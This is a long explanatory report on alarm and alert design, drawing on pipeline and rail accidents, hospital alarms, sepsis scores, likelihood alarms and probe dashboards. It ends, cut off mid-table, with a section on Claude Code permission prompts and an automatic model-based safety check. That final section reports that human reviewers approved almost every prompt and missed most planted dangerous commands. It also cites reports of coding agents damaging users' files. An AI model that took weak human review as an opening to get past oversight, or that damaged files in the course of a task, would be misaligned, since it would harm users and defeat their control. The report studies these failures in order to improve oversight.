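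By 2012 Enbridge had already re-emphasised the ten-minute rule, prohibited staff from overriding approved procedures, introduced written handovers between shifts and installed more flow meters on Line 6B. Analysts were now allowed to tell the control room only whether an alarm was valid, which should stop them from proposing a cause and a restart. But a yes-or-no answer gives them no obvious way to report that the software's result is inconclusive. Canada's pipeline regulator, the National Energy Board (2013), inspected the control room and found that many of the improvements were multi-year projects that Enbridge had not yet completed.

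In September 2009 the NTSB urgently recommended that the Metro check its circuits for stray signals. By the end of the year, technicians had tested 1,482 circuits and found 82 with the same type of fault as at Fort Totten. In eight of these the stray signal was strong enough to need correction, and the technicians could correct it by adjusting the transmitter's power. After the crash the Metro also had drivers control all trains by hand, while the automatic system still limited the trains' speed.

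### Explaining away a probe score

The operator of a robot with a probe faces much the same problem as the staff in Edmonton. The score is an inference from numbers that nobody in the control room can interpret directly, and it will usually have a plausible harmless explanation, such as new lighting, an unfamiliar object or a recent software update. As with column separation, that explanation may be true and still not rule out a problem. Robots fail more often on new tasks, so even if the probe is only reacting to a new task, that is a reason to check the robot.

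An alarm that clears can also mislead. Enbridge's leak alarm cleared on Sunday because the oil had stopped flowing, and operators took this to mean that nothing was wrong. A probe score might likewise fall when a robot arm pauses or an agent moves to another step, even though the original problem remains.

Probe warnings differ from these older alarms, which rested on known physics. Oil that enters a pipe has to come out or stay inside, and a train's axles conduct electricity. Enbridge's staff could have tested the harmless explanation by subtracting the oil that came out of the pipe from the oil that went in. A probe relies instead on a learned pattern linking a robot's activations to an event such as a dropped cup, and that pattern may not hold in a new setting. An operator therefore has better reason to doubt a probe than Enbridge's staff had to doubt the leak alarm. But the score itself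 offers fewer ways to settle that doubt, so the operator has to check another source, such as a camera or the agent's record of commands.

Accident reports can't show how often people are wrong to dismiss an alarm, because nobody investigates the many dismissals that turn out to be right. Researchers can measure that only in experiments where they control how many alarms are false. But the two accidents do suggest that before a robot continues after a probe alarm, someone should have to find positive evidence that continuing is safe, such as seeing on camera that the cup is firmly in the gripper. A plausible explanation for the score or a lack of complaints should not be enough.

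## Hospital alarms and sepsis scores: what repeated alerts do to staff

Accident reports describe only the few alarms that people should have acted on. Hospitals provide fuller evidence because their computers can store every alarm and researchers can randomly choose which patients' doctors see a warning. A sepsis score, which estimates whether a patient is becoming dangerously ill from an infection, works much like a probe score, although none of the hospital systems described here reads activations. Software turns measurements into a number and alerts staff when the number passes a threshold.

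### A month of alarms in intensive care

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and raises an alarm when a reading goes outside set limits. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors raised more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. About 85% were silent text messages, because the hospital reserved sounds for alarms it considered clinically important. That still left 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear about 16 an hour from them alone, more than the 12 an hour considered manageable under refinery standards.

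Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 audible heart-rhythm alarms. They compared seven electrical traces of the heart with blood pressure and oxygen readings from the same moment and found that 88.8% of the alarms were false.

| Alarm | Number checked | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Heart has stopped | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm, no effective heartbeat) | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast rhythm, dangerous if it lasts) | 3,861 | 87% |
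| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (needs no treatment) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient produced 45% of the checked alarms. This patient's heart signal was weak in most of the traces, so the software missed heartbeats, although the signal in one trace was strong enough for the software to count them. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

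Many of the true alarms needed no response either. Guidelines recommend drug treatment for ventricular tachycardia only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. If we exclude one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, 12 of the true alarms were for episodes that long, all of them life-threatening. These made up about one in 300 of all ventricular tachycardia alarms.

Better settings would have prevented many of the alarms. One patient had a permanently irregular heartbeat of 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the alarm threshold of 130, and set off 211 alarms an hour for six days. The nurse could have raised the threshold to 150. In the one unit that monitored for poor blood supply to the heart, 91% of those alarms lasted less than a minute, although the medical criterion requires a change that lasts at least that long. Waiting one minute before sounding the alarm, to see whether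 the change persisted, would have removed nearly all of them.

Staff also couldn't always see the evidence that an alarm was false. A patient brushing their teeth can produce interference that looks like a fatal rhythm. In 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, only one of the seven traces was free of interference, and the bedside screen showed only two traces. A nurse often had to print all seven to see the normal heartbeat.

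Under such conditions, staff respond to alarms more slowly, less often or less carefully, which is usually called alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how people responded to them. They cite the case of a hospital patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue or established how closely it is related to the number of alarms. More alarms probably make it worse, but there is no established safe number for designers to use.

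### Reminders that doctors stop accepting

Electronic patient records interrupt doctors with alerts too, for example when a new prescription could interact with another drug. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of alerts, meaning they carried on without following them.

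Ancker and colleagues tested two possible explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. One is overload, where people get so many alerts, most of them uninformative, that they have no time to pick out the useful ones. The other is that people stop noticing any message they have seen often enough. The team studied about 1.6 million drug alerts and reminders about care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders, and clinicians accepted under 1% of the drug alerts.

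The results fit overload better. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder, so two more would roughly halve acceptance. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year, and acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in this share. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

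If people grew used to a message, acceptance of a new reminder should have started high and then fallen. Only one of the six new reminders, for flu vaccination, followed this pattern, and patients seen late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders are not many, and an earlier study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial did find such a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

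Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, so the extra reminders may not have caused the lower acceptance. Clinicians with many reminders may differ in other ways, such as treating more complicated patients. The case against repeats doesn't depend on the cause, because clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. The repeats interrupted them and almost never changed a prescription.

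### Why a high override rate need not mean fatigue

A doctor who overrides an alert may be making a mistake, or may be judging soundly from information the software lacks. Suppose two doctors each get 100 alerts, of which 10 matter.

| | Important alerts accepted | Unimportant alerts accepted | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% |
| Doctor B | 2 of 10 | 8 of 90 | 90% |

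Two doctors can have the same override rate even if one uses the alerts perfectly and the other misses most of the dangers. To tell them apart, someone has to check which alerts were right.

Changes in the override rate can mislead in the same way. After one hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. They may have begun to pay more attention, but the rate could also have fallen without any change in their behaviour. If pharmacists accept 7 alerts out of 100, and the hospital removes 50 that they always reject, they will accept 7 out of the remaining 50, which is an override rate of 86%.

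Ancker and colleagues describe another study that gives better evidence of a real loss of attention. Experts read patients' records and judged which overrides were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that had arrived at the same time. A team that runs a probe could do a similar check by comparing a sample of dismissed alarms with recordings of what the robot did next. A falling response rate alone would not show whether operators had become careless or had correctly learned that the probe was poor.

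### The Epic sepsis scores

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and prompt treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a sepsis score in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside test of the score on 38,455 hospital stays. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the score had an AUROC of 0.63, detected 33% of sepsis cases and raised false alarms in 17% of stays without sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that about 18% of stays triggered an alert, and that an alert raised the chance of sepsis only from about 7% to 12%.

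*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the model. One problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who has just ordered antibiotics probably already suspects an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

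Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, after each had adjusted it. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. It still ranked patients well when the team counted only scores from before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. In the cases it caught, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of staff. But the test left out 10 to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because they began in the first hour, before a key blood test was available to the model.

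The threshold needed to detect 60% of cases also differed between sites. On the 100-point scale, it was 14 at one site and 37 at another, and a score of 30 would have raised an alarm at only two of the four sites. With these thresholds, between 13 and 26% of the patients with an alert went on to develop sepsis.

That precision counts each patient once, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. Suppose four patients each have high scores for ten hours, and one of them then develops sepsis. Counted by patient, the precision is 25%. But the four patients have 160 high scores in total, and only 16 come in the four hours before the sepsis begins, so the precision for predicting sepsis within four hours is 10%. Across the four health systems it was lower still, with one correct warning for every 24 to 69 high scores. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeats, and modelled a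 rule that allows no further alert for eight hours after the first. A probe that scores a robot at every step needs a similar rule.

### Did sepsis alerts save lives?

Accuracy tests don't measure how alerts affect care, and few studies have tried to. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency care, and only three of them measured what happened after hospitals began to use the alerts. In one of the three, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60% without it.

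Another of the three concerned the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. Adams and colleagues published results in 2022 for 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. This doesn't show that the alert saved those patients, because clinicians may have responded faster when the signs were plain or the ward was quiet, and either could also affect survival. The study also didn't compare hospitals that have the alert with hospitals that don't.

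SCREEN, a trial in five Saudi hospitals that Arabi and colleagues published in 2025, made that second comparison. Its alert used a simple rule instead of machine learning, appearing when a patient met at least two of three criteria based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. As the trial's *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes, all 45 wards began with the alert hidden. The wards then switched it on in random order, five in each later period. The software calculated the alert on every ward throughout, so the researchers knew when it would have appeared on the wards where it was hidden.

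Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises medical trials, gives the results for about 60,000 admissions. On wards with visible alerts, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards without them. After statistical adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 7 to 23%). These results can both be right because wards switched the alert on one after another, so patients with visible alerts were more likely to come from the later months of a trial that ran through the pandemic. Of these patients, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. Switching the wards on in random order allows a causal claim, but the claim depends on how well the statistical model separated the alert's effect from everything else that changed over those two years. Sensible Medicine, a newsletter by doctors, criticised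 the published article for not discussing how small the absolute effect was.

When alerts were visible to staff, about 15% of admissions triggered at least one, and the typical patient with an alert had three. Nurses and doctors each acknowledged the alerts for nearly three-quarters of these patients. Staff gave intravenous fluids within 12 hours to 14% of them, compared with 7% of similar patients whose alerts stayed hidden. This extra activity may have caused harm. With visible alerts, the adjusted odds of starting dialysis or similar treatment were 20% higher, and the odds of infection with *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, were 30% higher.

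### An accurate kidney alert that didn't help

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss because it causes no symptoms at first. A computer can easily detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up alert on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Software randomly assigned patients to a visible or hidden alert, which gives this study the strongest design of those described here for judging an alert's effects.

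The alert's precision was more than 99%. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have had the condition, because of laboratory errors. Doctors evidently noticed the alert, since they ordered fluids and tests slightly more often and recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients with the alert, compared with 63% of those without it. But the trial found no benefit from the alert. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with it had got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without it.

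At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients with the alert died (15.6%), compared with 33 without it (8.6%). Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, and the death rate for such patients in the two years before the trial had also been 8.6%. Wilson and colleagues found that fluids, medicines, kidney consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. They suggest that the alert may have distracted doctors from more important work or pushed them to act when nothing was needed.

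This finding is less certain than the overall result. Only 765 patients were at these two hospitals, and the team grouped hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the data. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with the alert than without it. Wilson and colleagues call the finding hypothesis-generating and warn against attributing it to the hospitals' non-teaching status. Still, the ethics boards had waived patients' consent for the trial because a message that only gives information seemed to carry minimal risk. Vasudev and colleagues' warnings to AI agents also looked harmless, but they made the agents fail more often.

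Adding treatment advice to an alert doesn't necessarily help patients. In a trial with 2,208 patients, Li, Wu and colleagues (*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, 2024) combined an alert for acute kidney injury with recommended measures. Doctors diagnosed and treated the condition more often, but patients did no better. A warning can only help if the action it prompts works, and acute kidney injury has few proven treatments.

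### Attempts to interrupt less

Recent reviews suggest that hospitals still have the problem Drew and colleagues measured in 2013. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found 48 studies of alerts from wearable sensors, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work. In some hospitals, staff had switched the alarms off.

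*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes several remedies. Some hospitals have tried tiers, in which only the most serious alerts interrupt. Others require a written reason for overriding a serious alert, or use software that learns which alerts a doctor always rejects. Each has proved feasible at single hospitals, which is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere. The learning software is also dangerous because it will learn to hide a type of alert that a doctor has been wrongly rejecting.

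Making alerts silent is another option, but Drew and colleagues argue that nurses still notice text messages on the monitor and have to decide whether to respond. Silent messages about interference can also matter, because the monitor stops checking the heart rhythm if the interference continues.

Clinicians don't object to every message. One doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because keeping track of them took so much attention. Similarly, a person supervising 20 robot arms might want one message saying that all the arms have finished a batch and which ones need checking.

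### What the more useful alerts had in common

No trial has varied the features of an alert one at a time, so any explanation of why some alerts worked better rests on comparing different systems, hospitals and diseases. Precision clearly affects how much work an alert creates, but it isn't enough to make the alert useful. The kidney alert was correct more than 99% of the time, and patients did no better with it.

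The alerts differed more clearly in what staff could do next. SCREEN's alert opened a structured assessment with recommended tests and treatments, and sepsis has treatments that work if they start early. The kidney alert in Wilson and colleagues' trial linked to a list of low-risk tests but didn't point out, for example, that the patient was taking a drug that could harm the kidneys. Wilson and colleagues note that a successful alert programme for children did give such specific advice. A probe alarm on a robot arm could offer the two or three actions that are safe at that moment, such as holding still, putting the object down or handing over control.

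In SCREEN, it was also clear who should respond. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the alerts went to the patient's nurse and physician, whom the hospital had trained and expected to acknowledge them. The kidney alert popped up for anyone who opened the patient's record and could place orders, typically seven people per patient, and each could reasonably assume another would act. Operators could assume the same if a probe alarm appears on every screen in a control room. The alarm could instead go to one operator first, then to a second if the first doesn't respond in time.

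Timing may also have counted against the kidney alert, which appeared when a clinician opened the record, usually to do something else. One interviewed doctor described dismissing such pop-ups for that reason. But once a clinician had agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the alert did not appear to them again for 48 hours. An operator who has checked a robot and found nothing wrong should get a similar break from that alarm until the robot starts a new task.

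## Graded displays: experiments with likelihood alarms and probe dashboards

Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on with other work while the system is silent. A nurse who no longer trusts a monitor's alarms may still assume the patient is safe when it is silent, and look after another patient until it sounds. Meyer argues in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* that frequent false alarms should reduce compliance, while frequent missed dangers should reduce reliance.

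When an alarm has a single threshold, moving it reduces either misses or false alarms and increases the other. A graded display might ease this trade-off by showing operators which alarms are doubtful. Researchers have tested the idea in simulated factories and aircraft since the 1980s, with mixed results. Displays of probe readings are much newer, and there is little evidence yet about how people use them.

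### Whether false alarms or misses do more damage

After many false alarms, people may respond late to a true one or ignore it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. But they don't always become sceptical enough. In an experiment Meyer reported in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, students used a warning indicator in a task that resembled controlling a production process. They partly adjusted to how good the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout.

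In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared the two kinds of error directly. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. Three of the four groups had a voice alarm, and the researchers told those groups which kind of error to expect.

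| Group | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect alarm | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s |
| Many false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s |
| Many misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s |

The group with false alarms took more than twice as long to respond to a failure as the group with no alarm. Before any alarm had sounded, these students also did worse at the joystick task than those with a perfect alarm. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance. Misses reduced only reliance. Students whose alarm missed most failures watched the gauge themselves, but when the alarm did sound, they responded as fast as the group with a perfect one.

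Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms do more to convince them that the whole system is bad. Some of the delay was also sensible, since 44% of the alarms were false and it was worth checking the gauge before responding.

These groups were small, and four out of five harmless trials set off a false alarm. At lower error rates, the result can reverse. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a similar joystick task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. One group's alarm system produced 10 false alarms and 10 misses, and another's produced 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The second group did better at both tasks. About 70% of its alarms were true, compared with 8% in the earlier example of a probe that watches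 for rare dangers.

Evidence from real control rooms is also mixed. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar records of 497 alerts about aircraft that seemed likely to get too close. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss more true ones or respond to them later. They had often acted before the alert appeared, because they were already watching the aircraft on radar. An operator who supervises 20 robots can't watch each one as closely, so this result may not carry over. It also comes from only five facilities, and false alerts can be much more common elsewhere. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African control centre where experts classed 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months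 as false.

### Alarms with more than one level of certainty

A likelihood alarm has at least two thresholds. It might turn amber when a problem is possible and red when one is probable. Designers hope operators will act at once on red, check amber when they have time, and waste less effort on false alarms.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a likelihood alarm in 1988 with four people, who did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers indicated a problem. A simulated monitor gave the likelihood of a problem in colours or synthetic speech. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary, the graded warnings helped people judge the numbers when the tracking was difficult, but had no effect on the tracking itself.

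Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test in 2014. Sixty people in Berlin acted as chemical plant operators. They calculated orders for supplies and decided every eight seconds whether to repair a container of the finished product. They earned 1.5 points for a correct order and lost 2 points for a wrong decision about a container. Half had an ordinary red alarm. The other half got the same number of alerts, split into amber for "possibly too high" and red for "too high". Some participants in each half could also check a container before deciding, by counting marks in a picture.

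| | Ordinary alarm | Likelihood alarm: amber | Likelihood alarm: red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 100 containers | 68 | 52 | 16 |
| No check available: repaired | 67% | 31% | 99% |
| Check available: repaired without checking | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| Check available: checked | 92% | 92% | 37% |

When participants couldn't check the containers, those with the likelihood alarm made fewer wrong decisions about them. When they could check, this difference disappeared, because people with either alarm checked most of the doubtful containers. The likelihood alarm still left more time for orders. Based on the figures in the table, it reduced checks from about 63 to 54 per 100 containers.

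However, the cry-wolf effect had shifted to the amber alerts. People ignored more than two-thirds of these when they had no way to check them. An amber light on a robot display is therefore risky unless the operator can quickly look at the robot. Checking was also unusually easy in the experiment because the picture always showed the right answer, which a camera view of a robot's grip may not do.

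Other researchers found no benefit. Wickens and Colcombe had pilots use both an ordinary alarm and one with an extra amber level. The extra level did not generally help them detect conflicts, and in the first experiment their joystick errors rose by about 7% with it. In the second, they detected conflicts less accurately with the extra level when the joystick task was hard. Colcombe reports four experiments in which likelihood alarms did not make up for the drawbacks of a lower threshold.

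Wiczorek and Manzey question whether the pilots' display was a likelihood alarm, because its levels depended on how close the aircraft would come to each other. The objection is somewhat persuasive, but the amber cases were also the hardest to judge, since they lay at the boundary between a conflict and a safe pass. Another possible explanation is that the Berlin participants could respond differently to each level, repairing on red and checking on amber, while the pilots had to inspect the same traffic display after either signal.

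More alarm levels won't necessarily help. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey compared four levels with three (counting "all clear" as a level) because they suspected that people might simplify the four-level system by treating the two lower levels alike and the two upper levels alike.

### Cockpit levels show how fast to act

Aircraft designers grade alerts by urgency instead of certainty. The US airworthiness rules for large passenger aircraft define three levels:

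| Level | When the crew must know | When the crew must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Less urgently | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must also get the crew's attention through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. An engine fire gets a red warning because the crew has to act at once, even if the fire detector is no more reliable than a sensor that triggers only an advisory.

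A probe score gives only the likelihood of a problem. A display that turned red at 80% would do so for a 90% chance of putting a sponge in the wrong place, but not for a 30% chance of dropping a full glass in the next three seconds. The display's colours should therefore also reflect how serious the problem would be and how much time is left to respond, as refinery alarm priorities do.

### A dashboard of what a chatbot assumes about its user

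Chen, Wu and colleagues at Harvard showed probe readings to ordinary users in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older open chatbot model, to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as the model represented them. After each message, the system added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and the probes read the activations at its last word. A panel beside the chat showed the most likely category for each attribute with a percentage.

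Users could also set an attribute to 0% or 100%, which changed the model's activations and therefore its answers. When the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. When one participant made the same change, the chatbot shortened a Maldives itinerary from ten days to eight.

The probes identified the right category 94 to 98% of the time in conversations written by language models, but with the 19 people in the user study they averaged 78% for age, gender and education after six messages. Over whole conversations, their accuracy averaged 70% for men and 59% for women. Most participants were students or researchers, so a broader group might have given different results.

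Some of these errors were still informative. One man's panel showed him as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, so the probe had apparently detected how the model represented him. A robot's operator could face the same ambiguity, because a high failure score may mean that the grip is poor or only that the robot's network represents it as poor.

Participants liked the panel, and ten of them linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurate its picture of them was. But users know their own age and can spot a wrong reading at once, while an operator usually can't check a robot's failure score so easily. The study also didn't test whether the percentages helped people make better decisions, which is what matters most for a warning display.

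### Highlighting doubtful names as a model writes

A later use of probes marks individual words. Language models sometimes invent names, dates or court cases, an error called hallucination. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect such inventions while the model is still writing:

1. The researchers had several models write long, detailed answers.
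2. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported or not.
3. The probe learned to give a high score to at least one token in each invented item and low scores to every token in a supported one.
4. As the model writes a new answer, the probe scores each token. In the paper's example, a yellow highlight becomes stronger as the score rises, and scores below 0.4 get none.

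On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and detected 65% of invented items at a false alarm rate of 10%. A stronger version, which also slightly alters the model, detected 72%. The best alternative, which has the model answer several times and measures how much the meanings differ, detected 39%.

Suppose an answer contains 100 names, of which 10 are invented. At these rates, the stronger probe would mark about seven invented names and nine real ones. A reader who checked all 16 would find most of the invented names but miss the three left unmarked. Reliance matters here as much as compliance, because a reader may assume that someone has verified the names that aren't highlighted. The probe was also trained mainly to find invented items, so it may miss a sentence that attributes a real ruling to a real judge who didn't issue it.

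The labels were imperfect too. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a separate test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

They also tried an automatic response on short factual questions, where the system stopped and answered "I don't know" if any token scored above a threshold. Reducing wrong answers meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct ones. A false highlight does much less harm, since the reader still has the answer and only needs to check one name. But the experiments tested the probe's accuracy, not whether readers would check.

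### Displays that people ignored or trusted too much

Two studies from 2026 measured how people respond to displays of information about an AI system's reliability, though neither display used a probe. In *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026), 15 people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks while researchers secretly introduced errors into some of its answers. The screen showed one number for how trustworthy the chatbot was and another for how much the participant seemed to trust it. If the second number was too high, a fixed message appeared: "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes."

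When the message appeared on its own, the estimate of the participant's trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. The message was identical every time and didn't point to a particular error, so participants had little reason to change their minds. When the researchers also had the chatbot correct or explain an answer, the estimate changed in 19 of 21 cases, more often up than down.

This is weak evidence against warning messages in general. The study had no comparison group without the message, and the trust estimate depended mostly on whether people accepted the chatbot's answers. The system also updated its trustworthiness score before participants had seen the faulty answer, so it sometimes recorded people as trusting the chatbot too much before they could notice the error.

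Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. They asked 57 people with some experience of AI to review 20 verdicts, 14 of them correct, from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. One group saw only the verdicts, another could explore the reasons for them on a dashboard, and a third could ask a chatbot about the reasons.

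| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Made the right decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved decisions overall, but they also led people to abandon correct judgements. The chatbot group did hardly better than the 70% they would have scored by accepting every verdict. To make participants study the explanations, the researchers had chosen cases in which the software's stated confidence was no guide to whether it was right. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would rely more appropriately on a well-calibrated display.

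### What an operator should do at 0.8

Operators can easily misread the numbers on a continuous gauge, even though it seems to give them the most information. Suppose the probe's score peaked at about 0.8 in 200 of a robot's past runs, and 30 of those runs failed. A reading of 0.8 then means a 15% chance of failure. An operator who takes it to mean 80% will stop the robot far too often.

Suppose a stop takes two minutes and prevents a failure that would take ten minutes to clean up. Stopping all 200 runs would use 400 minutes to save 300. In general,

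stopping saves time only if p > 2/10 = 20%

where p is the true chance of failure. The team could correct the gauge to show 15% instead of 0.8, but 200 runs are too few to fix that figure exactly. The true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 20%, so small movements of the needle would mean little. The correction may also fail on new tasks, much as the same sepsis score meant different things at different hospitals.

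Often the operator has a third option, which is to look at the robot first. Suppose this takes 15 seconds and always shows whether the run is about to fail. The average cost in minutes is then 10p for carrying on, 2 for stopping at once, and 0.25 + 2p for looking and stopping only if necessary. Comparing the three gives the best action for each range:

| True chance of failure | If there is time to look | If there is no time to look |
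|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Carry on | Carry on |
| 3 to 20% | Look | Carry on |
| 20 to 88% | Look | Stop |
| Above 88% | Stop | Stop |

A rise from 40 to 60% doesn't change either column, so a display with a few levels would serve this operator as well as a gauge. The levels should also depend on the time available. At 50%, the display should prompt the operator to look if there is time; otherwise, the robot should probably stop by itself. A gauge could help with slower problems, where an operator can watch a reading climb over several minutes, but none of these experiments compared a gauge with a few fixed levels.

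The right amber and red thresholds would depend on the consequences of missed problems and false alarms, so a team can't simply copy another team's. It could test its own levels in a short trial with operators. If the operators respond to amber and red in the same way, the extra level isn't helping them decide what to do.

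## Permission prompts in Claude Code: people compared with an automatic check

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic. A user describes a task, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on the user's computer. Originally, the agent asked the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. These prompts worked like an alarm with its threshold at zero, because they appeared whether or not anything was wrong.

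People who get many permission prompts stop reading them closely. Software developers call this approval fatigue, and it resembles alarm fatigue among clinicians. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the March 2026 version of its automatic check, reports that users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. About half of command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and some of these rules covered any Python program, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

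*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review was part of the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has another language model check the agent's actions and block the dangerous ones. It became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions on 14 August 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

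### One dangerous command among many

To compare the check with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the automatic check blocked 89%.

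Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
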